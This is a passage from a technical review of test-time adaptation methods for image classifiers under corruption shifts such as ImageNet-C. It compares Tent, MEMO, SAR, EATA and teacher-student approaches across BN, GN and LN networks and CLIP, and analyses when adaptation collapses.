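The three ResNeXt-101s in the table have the same 32x8d architecture. Instagram pretraining removed the gain from re-estimation but left most of the gain from updates. Training with DeepAugment and AugMix left the gain from re-estimation nearly intact but cut the gain from updates by more than half. The ResNet-50 trained with the same augmentations fits this pattern, as updates lowered its mCE by only 8%, from 45.4 to 41.7.

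Augmentation does not always affect the updates in this way. On CIFAR-10-C, Rusak and colleagues adapted a WideResNet-40-2 trained with AugMix. Re-estimation lowered its error only from 11.2% to 10.8%, but entropy minimization lowered it a further 21%, to 8.5%. This result resembles that of the Instagram-pretrained ResNeXt more than that of the augmented one. The type of augmentation, the image size and the number of classes all differ between the two experiments.

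On the Instagram-pretrained network, RPL lowered error on all 15 corruptions compared with re-estimation alone. The largest gain was on glass blur, where error fell from 55.5% to 42.4%, and the smallest was on brightness, where it fell from 20.1% to 19.6%. The network was easier to adapt than the standard one. During tuning, one pass of entropy minimization at a fairly high learning rate lowered its mCE from 47.4 to 40.4, but the same setting raised the standard ResNeXt-101's mCE from 53.6 to 92.2.

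EfficientNet-L2 had the lowest starting error of any network Rusak and colleagues tested on ImageNet-C. For the unadapted network, the table uses the 28.9 they measured on the copy they adapted, not the originally published 28.3 they cite. RPL lowered the network's plain error over all severities from 22.7% to 17.1%. Its clean error is about 11.8%, so adaptation recovered roughly half the accuracy lost to corruption.

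Glass blur contributes a lot to that result, as its error fell from 40.5% to 21.4%. But the other 14 corruptions all improved too, by an average of 4.6 points, a reduction of about 21%. Most of the gain for the more robust networks came at the two harshest severities.

The EfficientNet-L2 results also show that updates can work while the network keeps its stored statistics. Wu and colleagues found that several methods failed under that condition on ordinary ResNets. A network whose stored statistics still fit the corrupted images wouldn't have that problem, which is consistent with the explanation Schneider and colleagues give for large-scale pretraining. Rusak and colleagues did not test whether the statistics fit, because they expected little gain from re-estimating them and left that step out.

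These gains depend on more tuning and computation than most online tests allow. Rusak and colleagues used the tuning corruptions to choose each network's learning rate and, except for EfficientNet-L2, the number of passes through the test images, which was five for RPL on ResNet-50. EfficientNet-L2 needed only one pass, but a learning rate ten times the chosen one raised its mCE on the tuning corruptions from 21.4 to 58.2. The relative reductions in the table are therefore better evidence of what adaptation can achieve with tuning than of what it achieves by default.

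### Adapting to one image at a time

Rusak and colleagues could use thousands of images with the same corruption. *MEMO* tests whether robust networks also gain from a single image. In Zhang, Levine and Finn (2021), in *MEMO*, the method makes many altered copies of the test image, averages the network's predictions over them and takes one gradient step to lower the entropy of the average. The network then classifies the original image and returns to its initial state. With $B$ copies $\tilde{x}_b$, the loss is

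$$\ell(x) = H\left(\frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B} p(y \mid \tilde{x}_b)\right)$$

The entropy of the averaged prediction differs from the average entropy of the separate predictions. Suppose a network choosing between two classes gives the first class a probability of 0.9 on one copy and 0.1 on the other. Both predictions are confident, and each has an entropy of 0.33 (using natural logarithms). But their average is 0.5 for each class, which has the maximum entropy of 0.69. *MEMO* therefore pushes the network to be both confident and consistent across copies.

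Zhang and colleagues combined the method with partial re-estimation. On the ResNets, they gave the stored statistics the weight of 16 images. The table also shows results for re-estimation alone. RVT*-small is a vision transformer designed for robustness that includes some BN layers. The third network's training mixes features and patches between images.

| Network and training | Unadapted mCE | Partly re-estimated | MEMO | Relative reduction with MEMO |
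|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, standard | 76.7 | 71.4 | 69.9 | 9% |
| ResNet-50, DeepAugment and AugMix | 53.6 | 51.3 | 49.8 | 7% |
| ResNet-50, moment exchange and CutMix | 74.8 | 71.0 | 69.1 | 8% |
| RVT*-small | 49.4 | 48.0 | 40.6 | 18% |

The network with the lowest starting error gained the most, in both absolute and relative terms. The gradient step in *MEMO* added 7.4 points for RVT*-small but only 1.5 for the standard ResNet-50, where most of the gain came from partial re-estimation. Minimizing entropy on the single image without altered copies barely helped RVT*-small (mCE 47.9), so the copies were essential.

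The RVT*-small result shows that a network can start with a much lower error than a standard ResNet-50 and still gain at least as much from adaptation. It doesn't show that robust training makes adaptation more effective, because RVT*-small also differs from the ResNets in architecture and Zhang and colleagues tuned its optimizer separately.

### Pretrained networks without batch normalization

Most of the networks discussed so far have BN layers, even where re-estimation didn't help. Rusak and colleagues also adapted a GN ResNet-50 from Big Transfer, a family of networks pretrained on large labeled collections. RPL lowered its mCE only from 55.0 to 54.4, and entropy minimization raised it to 56.4.

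This result is much weaker than the one for the Instagram-pretrained ResNeXt, which had BN and started from a similar score. No BN version of Big Transfer was available for comparison. However, Rusak and colleagues did train two small CIFAR-10 networks with the same architecture and training code, one with BN and one with GN.

| WideResNet-26-1 on CIFAR-10-C | Unadapted error | Re-estimated | Entropy minimization |
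|---|---|---|---|
| Batch normalization | 25.8% | 18.7% | 13.1% |
| Group normalization | 18.6% | not applicable | 18.0% |

After re-estimation, the BN network had almost the same error as the unadapted GN network. From there, updates lowered the error by 5.6 points on the BN network and 0.6 points on the GN network. The updates themselves worked better on the BN network, so its advantage here wasn't limited to correcting outdated statistics.

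However, this evidence covers only two simple objectives, entropy minimization and RPL. Entropy minimization improved the GN network on most corruptions but raised its error on Gaussian noise from 39.1% to 41.6%. Hwang and colleagues likewise found that Tent hurt performance on a GN ResNet-50, while methods that select training images more carefully gave large gains. None of these experiments tested such a method on the matched pair.

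Large gains without BN are also possible after self-supervised pretraining. Rusak and colleagues adapted ViT-S/16, a small layer-normalized vision transformer pretrained with DINO, which trains a student network to reproduce a teacher network's outputs without labels. They used the same objective to adapt the model to the corrupted images. Training all the weights lowered the mCE from 62.3 to 43.5, a reduction of 30%. Training only the affine layers lowered it to 51.8, a reduction of 17%.

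The SimCLRv2 ResNets gained little or nothing from re-estimation, while the DINO transformer gained a lot from gradient updates. Because both the networks and the methods differ, comparing self-supervised with supervised pretraining would require testing gradient updates on the SimCLRv2 ResNets too. The DINO result is closer to those for BeiT, another self-supervised transformer that kept a large relative gain.

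### CLIP and SigLIP on corrupted images

CLIP is a vision-language model trained on pairs of images and captions, with one encoder for images and another for text. To classify an image, it compares the image's features with those of short texts such as "a photo of a dog" and chooses the closest text. It therefore needs no training on ImageNet labels, and its accuracy without adaptation is called zero-shot accuracy.

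Broad pretraining did not make CLIP very accurate on ImageNet-C. In *BATCLIP* (2024), a CLIP model with a ViT-B/32 image encoder classified 23.2% of severity-5 images correctly, not far above the 18.2% of Sreeram and colleagues' unadapted ResNet-50. The accuracy of SigLIP, a related model with a different training loss, fell from 82.0% on clean images to 35.4% on corrupted ones.

Most earlier methods update only CLIP's image encoder or its text prompt. *BATCLIP* updates both encoders. For each class, it averages the features of the images assigned to that class and pulls this average toward the class's text features. It also pushes the averages of different classes apart and minimizes entropy.

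The table gives accuracy on ImageNet-C at severity 5 from *BATCLIP*.

| Method | CLIP ViT-B/32 | SigLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Unadapted | 23.2% | 35.4% |
| Tent | 24.1% | 37.6% |
| SAR | 28.1% | 39.6% |
| BATCLIP | 27.4% | 40.1% |

The best method removed 6% of CLIP's error and 7% of SigLIP's. RPL, which worked well for Rusak and colleagues, raised CLIP's accuracy by only 0.4 points. Corruption lowered SigLIP's accuracy by 46.6 points, so there was room for a larger gain, but the best method recovered only a tenth of that loss, compared with about half for EfficientNet-L2.

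A low starting accuracy therefore doesn't guarantee a large gain. CLIP started only five points above the ResNet-50 and gained about five points at best, while the ResNet-50 gained almost 25 with Tent alone. CLIP's image encoder has no BN statistics to re-estimate, but re-estimation accounted for only a little over half of the ResNet-50's gain, so the rest of the difference must have other causes.

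The shorter test stream is one possible explanation. The CLIP experiment used 5,000 images per corruption (about 79 batches), a tenth as many as the ResNet-50 experiment, and Tent needs many batches to have much effect. Tent also used a learning rate designed for other networks. Tent lowered CLIP's accuracy on all three types of noise but raised it by an average of 2 points on the other 12 corruptions.

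The number and difficulty of the classes may also matter. On CIFAR-10-C, which has ten classes, the same CLIP model started at 59.0% accuracy. BATCLIP raised accuracy to 68.3% in a stream of only 50 batches, removing 23% of the error, while Tent lowered it to 56.4%. On CIFAR-100-C, SAR did best, raising accuracy from 31.8% to 37.8%. CLIP can thus gain a good deal from adaptation on corrupted images, but the ImageNet-C results so far are weak.

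### Shifts other than corruption

A broader test of vision-language models suggests something similar, although it includes no corruption benchmark. *The Illusion of Progress?* (Sheng, Liang and colleagues, 2025) compared 15 adaptation methods under the same conditions on 15 datasets, including fine-grained sets of flowers or aircraft and several natural variants of ImageNet. It found that methods that adapt to each image separately offered only limited improvement over test-time prompt tuning (TPT), an early method that adjusts the text prompt to make predictions confident across altered copies of an image.

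Sheng and colleagues measured a CLIP ResNet-50 at 40.7% average accuracy on four ImageNet variants (ImageNet-V2, -R, -A and -Sketch). TPT raised it to 43.8%, and the best method reached 44.9%. SigLIP, with a ViT-B/16 encoder, rose from 67.3% to 72.4% at best. The relative error reduction was therefore larger for the stronger model, at 16% compared with 7%.

Most of SigLIP's gain with ZERO came from ImageNet-A, where accuracy rose from 45.1% to 61.8%. Accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch fell slightly. ZERO takes a vote among the model's most confident predictions on altered copies of the image, rather than adapting the network in the usual sense. Another method, which does train a small shift in the text features, reached nearly the same average, 72.2%. On the fine-grained datasets, no method improved SigLIP by more than 0.3 points.

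Sheng and colleagues used the settings recommended for each method instead of tuning them for each model, so better tuning might help SigLIP. The corruption experiments on EfficientNet-L2 showed that the learning rate alone can determine whether a strong network improves or fails.

For image classifiers, results on other shifts also depend on the dataset. On ImageNet-R, a collection of artistic renditions, re-estimation removed 3.9 points of error from both a standard ResNet-50 (63.8% to 59.9%) and the ResNeXt-101 trained with DeepAugment and AugMix (47.9% to 44.0%). RPL lowered EfficientNet-L2's error on ImageNet-R from 23.5% to 17.4%, a relative reduction of 26%, compared with a 15% reduction for the standard ResNet-50. On ImageNet-A, RPL removed only 10% of EfficientNet-L2's error. Zhang and colleagues also tested *MEMO* on the Instagram-pretrained ResNeXt-101, but only on ImageNet-A,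 which contains no corrupted images.

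## When does adaptation make a network worse?

Most of the gains described so far were measured on favorable streams, where every image has the same corruption, the classes arrive in random order and each batch usually holds dozens of images. In 2023, Niu and colleagues removed these conditions one at a time. When the severity-5 images of ImageNet-C arrived sorted by class, Tent lowered the accuracy of a batch-normalized ResNet-50 from 18.0% to 2.1%.

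Two failures can make a network worse during adaptation, and they can occur together. In a BN network, a small or unrepresentative batch gives misleading means and variances. In a network with any kind of normalization, entropy minimization can cause collapse, where the network gives every image the same label.

### Batches that misrepresent the data

Sorting test images by class is harmful because re-estimating the BN statistics removes shifts caused by the class along with shifts caused by the corruption. Suppose a channel responds to fur. Over all classes it has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, but over pictures of dogs it has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.5. In a batch that contains only dogs, re-estimation subtracts 2 and divides by 0.5, so a typical dog picture gets a value of 0. Later layers were trained with 0 as the value for an average amount of fur, so they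 lose a clue that the picture shows a dog.

When a batch contains only one image, the BN layer computes each channel's mean and variance over the positions in that image, so each channel's output has the same mean and spread whatever the image shows. Later layers still receive information about where a filter responded, but not about how strongly it responded overall.

When the stream mixes corruptions, the network normalizes all of them with the same mean and variance. Schneider and colleagues found that re-estimation alone makes almost no difference in this case.

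Niu and colleagues ran Tent on a ResNet-50 with batch normalization, a ResNet-50 with group normalization, and a base-size vision transformer (ViT) with layer normalization. They used batches of 64, except when images arrived one at a time, for which they reduced the learning rate. The mixed stream combined all 15 corruptions.

| Network | Severity | Unadapted | Sorted by class | Mixed corruptions | One image at a time |
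|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, BN | 5 | 18.0% | 2.1% | 2.3% | 0.1% |
| ResNet-50, GN | 5 | 30.6% | 22.0% | 13.4% | 21.5% |
| ViT-Base, LN | 5 | 29.9% | 47.3% | 16.5% | 47.7% |
| ResNet-50, BN | 3 | 39.7% | 3.4% | 41.1% | 0.2% |
| ResNet-50, GN | 3 | 54.0% | 55.4% | 33.1% | 55.2% |
| ViT-Base, LN | 3 | 53.8% | 69.5% | 70.2% | 69.2% |

On sorted and single-image streams, the BN network failed at both severities. We would expect this if the batches cause the failure, since a batch of only dog images is unrepresentative even when the images are fairly clear. Results for the GN network and the ViT depended much more on severity, and at severity 3 Tent improved both on these streams.

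The ViT starts with unusually low accuracy for the AugReg weights that Niu and colleagues link to, so some of its large gains may come from correcting a setup problem.

The same BN network does well on favorable streams. When Niu and colleagues used Tent to adapt it to each corruption separately, in batches of 64, it reached 42.6% accuracy at severity 5 and 59.0% at severity 3.

On the mixed stream at severity 5, EATA, which updates only on images with fairly confident predictions, raised the BN network's accuracy from 18.0% to 26.8%, even though, like Tent, it relies on statistics from mixed batches. Biased statistics therefore can't explain Tent's 2.3% accuracy by themselves. On the other two streams, EATA failed as badly as Tent, with 0.9% on sorted images and 0.1% on single images.

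On the mixed stream at severity 5, Tent's accuracy rose from 0.9% with batches of 32 to 16.4% with batches of 1,024, still below the unadapted network's 18.0%. Niu and colleagues attribute the rise to more accurate statistics. Another possible cause is that larger batches meant fewer updates that could damage the network. The 750,000 images make about 23,400 batches of 32 but only 733 of 1,024, and the learning rate was the same for both.

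A BN network can still adapt to single images if the method builds a batch from each one. Niu and colleagues added a rotation branch to the pretrained networks to use Sun and colleagues' test-time training with 20 altered copies of each image. On severity-5 Gaussian noise, this raised the BN network's accuracy from 2.2% to 21.2% and the GN network's from 18.0% to 40.9%. But it took 3,600 seconds to process 50,000 images on the GN network, while Tent took 110.

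### How entropy minimization leads to collapse

The GN network can fail even on an ordinary stream, with images in random order and all classes equally common. Niu and colleagues ran Tent on the network with such a stream of images, corrupted by Gaussian noise. At severity 3, Tent worked and its gradients stayed in a stable range. At severity 5, the gradients suddenly grew, then shrank almost to zero, and the network came to predict a single class for every image.

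The entropy formula explains why the gradients vanish. If $p_k$ is the probability of class $k$ and $z_k$ is the score from which the network computes it, then

$$\frac{\partial H}{\partial z_k} = -p_k(\log p_k + H)$$

With two classes, this gradient has a size of about 0.20 when one class has a probability of 0.9, and about 0.007 when that probability is 0.999. A network that gives every image the same label with near certainty therefore has almost no gradient to move it away from that state. Its entropy is also close to the minimum, so it scores very well on Tent's objective.

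The sudden growth before the collapse needs another explanation. Niu and colleagues compared each image's entropy with the gradient it produced and concluded that some noisy images produce large gradients that disrupt adaptation.

Under severe noise, Tent works on the BN network but fails on the GN network when the stream is shuffled, and it fails on both when the stream is sorted. The networks may differ on the shuffled stream because a BN layer using batch statistics gives each channel a fixed spread over the batch, which makes it harder for all the images to end up with the same features. A GN layer normalizes each image separately, so it doesn't have this effect. Niu and colleagues did not test this explanation.

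### Collapses hidden in the averages

On the sorted stream at severity 5, Tent lowered the GN network's average accuracy by 8.6 points, but the effect varied considerably across corruptions.

| Corruption | GN unadapted | GN with Tent | ViT unadapted | ViT with Tent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 33.6% | 1.8% | 47.4% | 69.3% |
| Shot noise | 19.9% | 3.3% | 6.7% | 1.4% |
| Snow | 40.4% | 16.5% | 15.8% | 7.7% |
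| Frost | 47.4% | 21.9% | 26.3% | 12.0% |
| Low contrast | 36.3% | 42.2% | 43.9% | 66.1% |
| Pixelation | 28.4% | 49.4% | 44.5% | 69.4% |
| Brightness | 69.2% | 70.5% | 54.7% | 76.1% |
| Average of all 15 | 30.6% | 22.0% | 29.9% | 47.3% |

Tent raised the GN network's accuracy on four corruptions, by as much as 21 points on pixelation, and lowered it on the other eleven. Testing only on pixelated images would therefore wrongly suggest that entropy minimization suits GN networks well. The ViT gained 17.4 points on average, but this figure combines an average gain of 24 points on twelve corruptions with losses on shot noise, snow and frost, where the network was already weak.

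These low accuracies are also averages over the whole stream, so they don't show when accuracy began to fall. A network that adapts well for the first half of the stream and then collapses can still end with a moderate score.

Niu and colleagues also tested ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network with LN. Its average accuracy at severity 5 started at 47.7%, well above the other three networks, but Tent lowered it to 29.4% on the sorted stream. Accuracy on frost fell from 58.3% to 5.3%. Tent produced clear gains only on brightness, low contrast, pixelation and JPEG compression, the same four corruptions as for the GN ResNet-50. At severity 3, Tent raised the average from 65.4% to 67.5%, with large losses on snow and frost and gains on the other 13 corruptions. A high starting accuracy is evidently no guarantee against collapse, since the ViT started 17.8 points lower and gained a lot on the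 same kind of stream.

### How SAR tries to prevent collapse

Niu and colleagues designed SAR, short for sharpness-aware and reliable entropy minimization, for GN and LN networks. Like Tent, it trains the affine parameters of the normalization layers, but it freezes those in the last of the ResNet's four stages or the last three blocks of the ViT. For each batch, it does the following:

1. It computes the entropy of each prediction and ignores images whose entropy is above $0.4 \ln 1000 \approx 2.76$. A network that divided its probability equally among 16 classes would have an entropy of 2.77, just over the limit.
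2. It computes the gradient of the remaining images' entropy and moves the parameters a short distance in the direction that raises the entropy fastest.
3. It computes the gradient again at this worse point, returns to the original parameters and updates them with the new gradient.
4. It keeps a running average of the entropy and restores the original parameters if the average falls below 0.2.

The filter removes many of the images that produce large gradients. Niu and colleagues filter by entropy rather than by gradient size because typical gradient size differs between networks and corruptions, whereas entropy with 1,000 classes always lies between 0 and $\ln 1000$. But some images with confident predictions also produce large gradients, and these pass the filter.

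The next two steps deal with those remaining images. If $\theta$ stands for the trained parameters and $E$ for the entropy, SAR computes

$$\hat{\epsilon} = \rho\,\frac{\nabla E(\theta)}{\lVert \nabla E(\theta) \rVert}, \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\nabla E(\theta + \hat{\epsilon})$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\rho = 0.05$ is the length of the trial move. This favors flat regions, in which a small change to the parameters barely changes the entropy. A later update from a misleading image should then do less harm. The method is not very sensitive to $\rho$. On the ViT with shot noise, values from 0.03 to 0.1 all gave between 47% and 48% accuracy.

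SAR uses a reset because a collapsed network produces very low entropy. It keeps a running average of entropy, and at each update it multiplies the old average by 0.9 and adds 0.1 times the new entropy. If the average is 1 when a network collapses and every later entropy is close to 0, the average takes 16 updates to fall below 0.2.

SAR is almost as fast as Tent because it skips many images when updating the network. On 50,000 images with severe Gaussian noise, it used only 12,710 to update the GN network and took 115 seconds, compared with 110 for Tent.

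At severity 5, SAR's average accuracy on the sorted, mixed and single-image streams was 37.2%, 38.3% and 34.5% with the GN network, and 58.0%, 57.1% and 56.3% with the ViT. All six averages are higher than those of Tent and the unadapted networks. EATA did better than SAR on single images with the GN network, at 36.5%, but it needs 2,000 clean images in advance.

SAR also lowered accuracy on some corruptions, which its averages don't show. On the sorted stream, it lowered the GN network's accuracy on snow from 40.4% to 23.9% and on elastic distortion from 18.7% to 7.1%. With single images, it lowered the network's accuracy on fog from 33.6% to 25.7%. It improved the ViT on every corruption in both streams.

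Niu and colleagues also added the parts of SAR one at a time. The table shows average accuracy at severity 5.

| Method | GN, sorted | ViT, sorted | GN, single images | ViT, single images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy minimization | 24.6% | 47.6% | 24.7% | 48.8% |
| With the filter | 31.7% | 53.1% | 32.8% | 50.5% |
| With sharpness-aware updates too | 37.0% | 54.5% | 34.4% | 55.7% |
| With the reset too | 37.0% | 58.2% | 34.2% | 56.4% |

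The filter and the sharpness-aware updates prevent different collapses. On the sorted stream, the filter raised the GN network's accuracy on Gaussian noise from 3.2% to 34.5%. It had no effect on fog, where accuracy stayed near 2%. The sharpness-aware updates raised accuracy on fog to 49.3%.

In SAR, the reset mattered only for the ViT, whose 3.7-point gain on the sorted stream came from two corruptions. Accuracy rose from 19.7% to 49.1% on snow and from 22.1% to 48.3% on frost. Adding the same reset to Tent raised accuracy from 22.0% to 26.1% for the GN network and from 47.3% to 52.3% for the ViT, still well below SAR's results. On fog, the GN network reached only 8.9% with Tent and resets, because restoring the parameters does not prevent the next collapse.

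Freezing the last layers may also matter. On the mixed stream, the GN network reached 33.5% accuracy with the ablation's plain entropy minimization and 13.4% with Tent. Both methods minimize the same entropy with the same learning rate and batch size, so the 20-point difference most likely comes from freezing the last stage. Niu and colleagues did not test the effect of freezing separately.

### Are networks without batch normalization less stable?

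Adaptation does not always destabilize networks without BN, although some suspected that it would and that the well-known gains would therefore not carry over to more robust backbones. On the sorted and single-image streams at severity 5, Tent left the BN network with almost no correct predictions, while the GN network kept about two thirds of its accuracy and the ViT gained more than 17 points. Even on mixed corruptions, where all three lost accuracy, the BN network ended lowest.

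There is good evidence for the narrower claim that Tent is unstable on a GN ResNet-50 under severe corruption, even on an ordinary shuffled stream, where the BN network gains a great deal. Most published comparisons use severity 5 and shuffled streams, the conditions under which Tent does worst on GN networks and best on BN networks.

Tent usually helps the ViT, but Kojima and colleagues had to clip gradients to prevent collapse on severe noise, and Tent still failed on some corruptions. Niu and colleagues found that test-time training on the self-supervised rotation task worked well on the GN network, but its results on the ViT varied widely with the order of the images. Stability therefore depends on the combination of network and method. The three networks also differ in architecture and training, so these experiments don't show that normalization causes all of the differences in their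 results.

### Warning signs inside the network

In *Adapt in the Wild*, Niu and colleagues tracked two signs of collapse in the network's features. Besides the correlation between features, they measured inequity, the degree to which the features favor some classes. They average the features of a batch, pass the average through the classifier and compute

$$I = \log C + \sum_c p'_c \log p'_c$$

where $C$ is the number of classes and $p'_c$ is the probability the classifier gives to class $c$ for the average feature. If it gives every class the same probability, $I$ is 0. If it is certain of one class, $I$ is $\log C$, or about 6.9 for ImageNet.

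On severe Gaussian noise, inequity grew faster and faster during early adaptation of the GN ResNet-50, before the network collapsed. It was therefore an earlier warning sign than the correlation, which rose only at the collapse. Both measures were also higher on severely corrupted images before adaptation, which may help explain why collapse is more common at severity 5.

Niu and colleagues report that SAR triggered its reset only three times in all their experiments and that SAR², which penalizes both measures, never did. They also report that SAR² improved accuracy over SAR by 21.9%, presumably in percentage points, for a GN ResNet-50 that adapted continuously to streams with unevenly distributed classes.

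### How often recent methods collapse

The order of the images alone can determine whether a network collapses. Hwang and colleagues adapted the GN ResNet-50 to severity-5 fog 100 times for each method, each time showing the images one by one in a new random order. They counted a run as collapsed if accuracy was below 5%. They also adapted the GN network and a ViT-B/16 to all 15 corruptions in sequence without resetting them in between, and averaged those results over ten runs.

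| Method | Fog runs that collapsed (GN) | Mean accuracy on fog (GN) | All corruptions, no resets (GN) | All corruptions, no resets (ViT) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tent | 100% | 1.5% | 1.3% | 47.9% |
| DeYO | 66% | 21.0% | 12.5% | 60.7% |
| SaTeen | 62% | 23.6% | 10.8% | 61.6% |
| ReCAP | 33% | 39.2% | 13.9% | 61.4% |
| SAR | 0% | 33.2% | 12.7% | 59.2% |
| EATA | 0% | 46.2% | 27.3% | 59.9% |
| OriTTA | 0% | 59.0% | 40.8% | 62.9% |

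DeYO, SaTeen and ReCAP have very different average accuracies on fog, almost entirely because some collapse more often than others. When they don't collapse, they seem to work about equally well. If the collapsed runs averaged 2% accuracy, the other runs must have averaged between 57% and 59% for all three methods, close to the 59.0% of OriTTA, Hwang and colleagues' own method.

Small experiments are unreliable when a method collapses in only some runs. A method that collapses in a third of its runs has about a 30% chance of not collapsing in any of three runs, a common number of repetitions. ReCAP would then appear to reach 57% or 58% on fog instead of 39%. SAR never collapsed, but it averaged about the same as the unadapted network.

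Without resets between corruptions, every method except OriTTA ended below the GN network's unadapted accuracy of 30.6%. Continuing without resets helped DeYO at first. After adapting to Gaussian noise, it reached 48.8% on shot noise, compared with 43.3% when it started fresh. A test that ended after three corruptions would have favored leaving out the resets, but by the last corruption DeYO's accuracy was 0.2%.

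The ViT was far more stable. Continuing without resets lowered most methods' accuracy by only 2 to 4 points, and SAR gained 1.4. The main exception was EATA when each class arrived in one block, where its accuracy was 45.6% with resets and 9.1% without them. The ViT's LN layers don't depend on the mix of images in a batch, so this failure must come from the updates.

### Repeating the stream twenty times

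Even a stable method may fail if it runs long enough. Sójka, Masana and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation*, repeated the usual severity-5 sequence of corruptions 20 times. They studied methods that keep two copies of the network. One copy, the student, trains on the test images, using the predictions or features of the other copy, the teacher, as a guide. The teacher's weights are a slowly moving average of the student's:

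$$\theta^t_n = \beta\,\theta^t_{n-1} + (1-\beta)\,\theta^s_n$$

The usual $\beta$ is 0.999, so the original weights account for about 37% of the teacher after 1,000 batches and less than 1% after 5,000. By then, the teacher consists almost entirely of past versions of the student, and it passes their mistakes on to the current student.

Sójka and colleagues fixed the teacher at the original weights instead ($\beta = 1$). With a BN ResNet-50 and a simple loss that makes the student agree with the teacher, the moving teacher gave 27.3% accuracy on the usual sequence but 7.9% on the long one. The fixed teacher gave 28.8% and 31.3%, respectively. But fixing the teacher lowered the accuracy of CoTTA, a full method with additional safeguards, from 52.8% to 35.4% on the long sequence.

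The same experiments help separate the effects of biased statistics and bad updates. With batches of ten images, re-estimating the statistics without training raised the BN ResNet-50's accuracy on the long stream from 18.0% to 26.9%. Re-estimation reached 31.4% with batches of 64, so small batches did make the estimates worse. But Tent, which uses the same kind of batch statistics and also trains the network, fell to 4.7% with batches of ten, so its collapse came from the training.

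Sójka and colleagues then tested four teacher-student methods on five other networks. The table gives the range of the methods' average accuracies on the long streams.

| Network | Test images | Unadapted | Moving teacher | Fixed teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-26, GN | CIFAR-10-C | 67.3% | 24.8–75.7% | 60.8–79.6% |
| ResNeXt-50, BN | ImageNet-C | 21.1% | 35.6–42.1% | 35.4–42.7% |
| ViT-B16, LN | ImageNet-C | 39.8% | 40.6–42.8% | 40.7–43.5% |
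| Swin-T, LN | ImageNet-C | 28.3% | 23.6–30.6% | 27.0–30.9% |
| ConvNeXt-T, LN | ImageNet-C | 29.1% | 26.5–33.4% | 28.1–32.5% |

Swin-T is a small vision transformer that computes attention within local windows, and ConvNeXt-T is a small ConvNeXt. The fixed teacher raised the lowest result on the GN, Swin and ConvNeXt networks, but one method, PETAL, still left all three slightly or moderately less accurate than they were without adaptation.

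These results are optimistic because Sójka and colleagues used the test labels to choose the learning rates. Even so, the best method gained only 2.6 to 4.3 points on the three LN networks, compared with 21.6 points on the BN network. LN networks can gain more than this, since the ViT in Hwang and colleagues' experiment reached about 60% accuracy with several methods over a single pass through the corruptions.

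Re-estimation probably explains part of the BN network's advantage on long streams. It trains no parameters, so it can't accumulate errors, and by itself it raised the BN ResNet-50's accuracy by 13.4 points over the same 20 repetitions. Training updates can still erase that gain. With batches of 64, Tent ended the long stream at 11.1% accuracy, below both re-estimation alone and the unadapted network.

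## What did the benchmark studies of 2022 to 2024 find across architectures?

Most of the results so far come from papers that introduce a method, often in settings that suit it. A benchmark study runs many existing methods under common rules. *On Pitfalls of Test-Time Adaptation* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2023) compared ten methods this way. On ImageNet-C at severity 5, the best of them, SAR, removed 28% of the error for a batch-normalized ResNet-50, 18% for a group-normalized ResNet-50 and 43% for a base-size vision transformer.

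Large gains therefore don't require BN, as results from Kojima and colleagues on twelve backbones and from Niu and colleagues on three networks had already suggested. But the benchmark studies differ on how much transformers gain, and even on whether Tent helps them.

### Four studies with different tuning rules

*Benchmarking Test-Time Adaptation against Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Yu, Sheng and colleagues, 2023) tested 13 methods. *Bag of Tricks for Fully Test-Time Adaptation* (Mounsaveng, Chiaroni and colleagues, 2023) focused on Tent and ways to make it work with small batches. In their survey criticizing outdated backbones, Wang and colleagues (a different group from the one that introduced Tent) moved eight methods from convolutional networks to vision transformers.

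| Study | Compared | Batch size | How it chose the settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | Ten methods | 64 | With the labels of the test images |
| Yu and colleagues | 13 methods | 64 for most methods | By results on Gaussian noise |
| Mounsaveng and colleagues | Tent with added techniques, and two rivals | 16 down to 1 | By results on four extra corruptions |
| Wang and colleagues | Eight methods | 16 and 1 | One default for all, with variations tested separately |

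The next table shows results on ImageNet-C at severity 5 for methods that go through the test images only once. For the two studies that used small batches, the results are for batches of 16. Gains and losses are in percentage points, and a blank means the figure is missing from the study's results tables.

| Study | Backbone | Unadapted error | Lowest adapted error | Best gain | Worst loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
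| Zhao and colleagues | ResNet-50, BN | 82.4% | 59.1% (SAR) | 23.3 | 17.0 (MEMO) |
| Zhao and colleagues | ResNet-50, GN | 70.4% | 58.0% (SAR) | 12.4 | 24.1 (CoTTA) |
| Zhao and colleagues | ViT-Base, LN | 66.9% | 37.8% (SAR) | 29.1 | 31.8 (CoTTA) |
| Yu and colleagues | ResNet-50, BN | 81.8% | 51.7% (EATA) | 30.1 | 0.2 (LAME) |
| Yu and colleagues | ViT-B/16, LN | 68.4% | 35.2% (EATA) | 33.2 | 0.2 (LAME) |
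| Wang and colleagues | ViT-B/16, LN | 63.2% | 46.7% (ROID) | 16.5 | 36.7 (MEMO) |
| Wang and colleagues | Swin-Base, LN | 54.6% | 54.4% (RoTTA) | 0.2 | 34.2 (CoTTA) |
| Mounsaveng and colleagues | ResNet-50, BN | | 53.1% (Tent, all techniques) | | |
| Mounsaveng and colleagues | ResNet-50, GN | | 53.5% (Tent, all techniques) | | |
| Mounsaveng and colleagues | ViT-Base, LN | | 40.2% (Tent, all techniques) | | |

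Three of these methods have not come up before. LAME corrects only the network's output probabilities. RoTTA adapts on a small memory of recent images, balanced across the predicted classes. ROID counts images more heavily when their predictions are certain and varied, and it keeps averaging the adapted weights with the original ones. The Swin row leaves out ROID because the reported error rate, 31.75%, is identical to ROID's average on CIFAR-100-C and may be a copying mistake.

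The worst losses are weak evidence about the backbones. MEMO normally resets to the original network after each image, and its error on Zhao and colleagues' batch-normalized ResNet-50 reached 99.4% only when it kept its changes from one image to the next. With resets, the error was 81.3%, slightly lower than without adaptation.

CoTTA's losses may come from its implementation. On a BN ResNet-50, Zhao and colleagues measured 94.4% error for CoTTA, while Yu and colleagues measured 61.1%. Zhao and colleagues still measured 94.0% when they reset the network after every batch and used the true labels to pick its best version. The unadapted parameters were among the versions they could pick, so harmful updates alone can't explain the high error.

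### The same methods on BN and GN networks

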